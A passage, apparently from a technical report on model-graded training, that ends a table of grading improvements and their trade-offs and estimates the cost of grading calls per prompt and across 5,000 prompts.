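| Selecting criteria by preference | Little after selection | About 1,000 preference pairs | Criteria that don't reflect what people want |
| Adding decided cases | Longer prompts | A few to a few hundred verdicts | Misreadings that graders share |
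| Training on the spread of verdicts | None | Individual verdicts from many people | False certainty about disputed cases |

Grading calls are fairly cheap. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 of them, or about 0.18 cents each. At that rate, grading 16 responses to a prompt on 11 criteria costs about 32 cents. Using five wordings or five graders raises this to $1.60. For 5,000 prompts, the totals are about $1,600 and $8,000. An expert's verdict costs far more than a model's, but a developer can reuse a set of expert-decided cases throughout training, while extra wordings and graders add to the cost of every training step.
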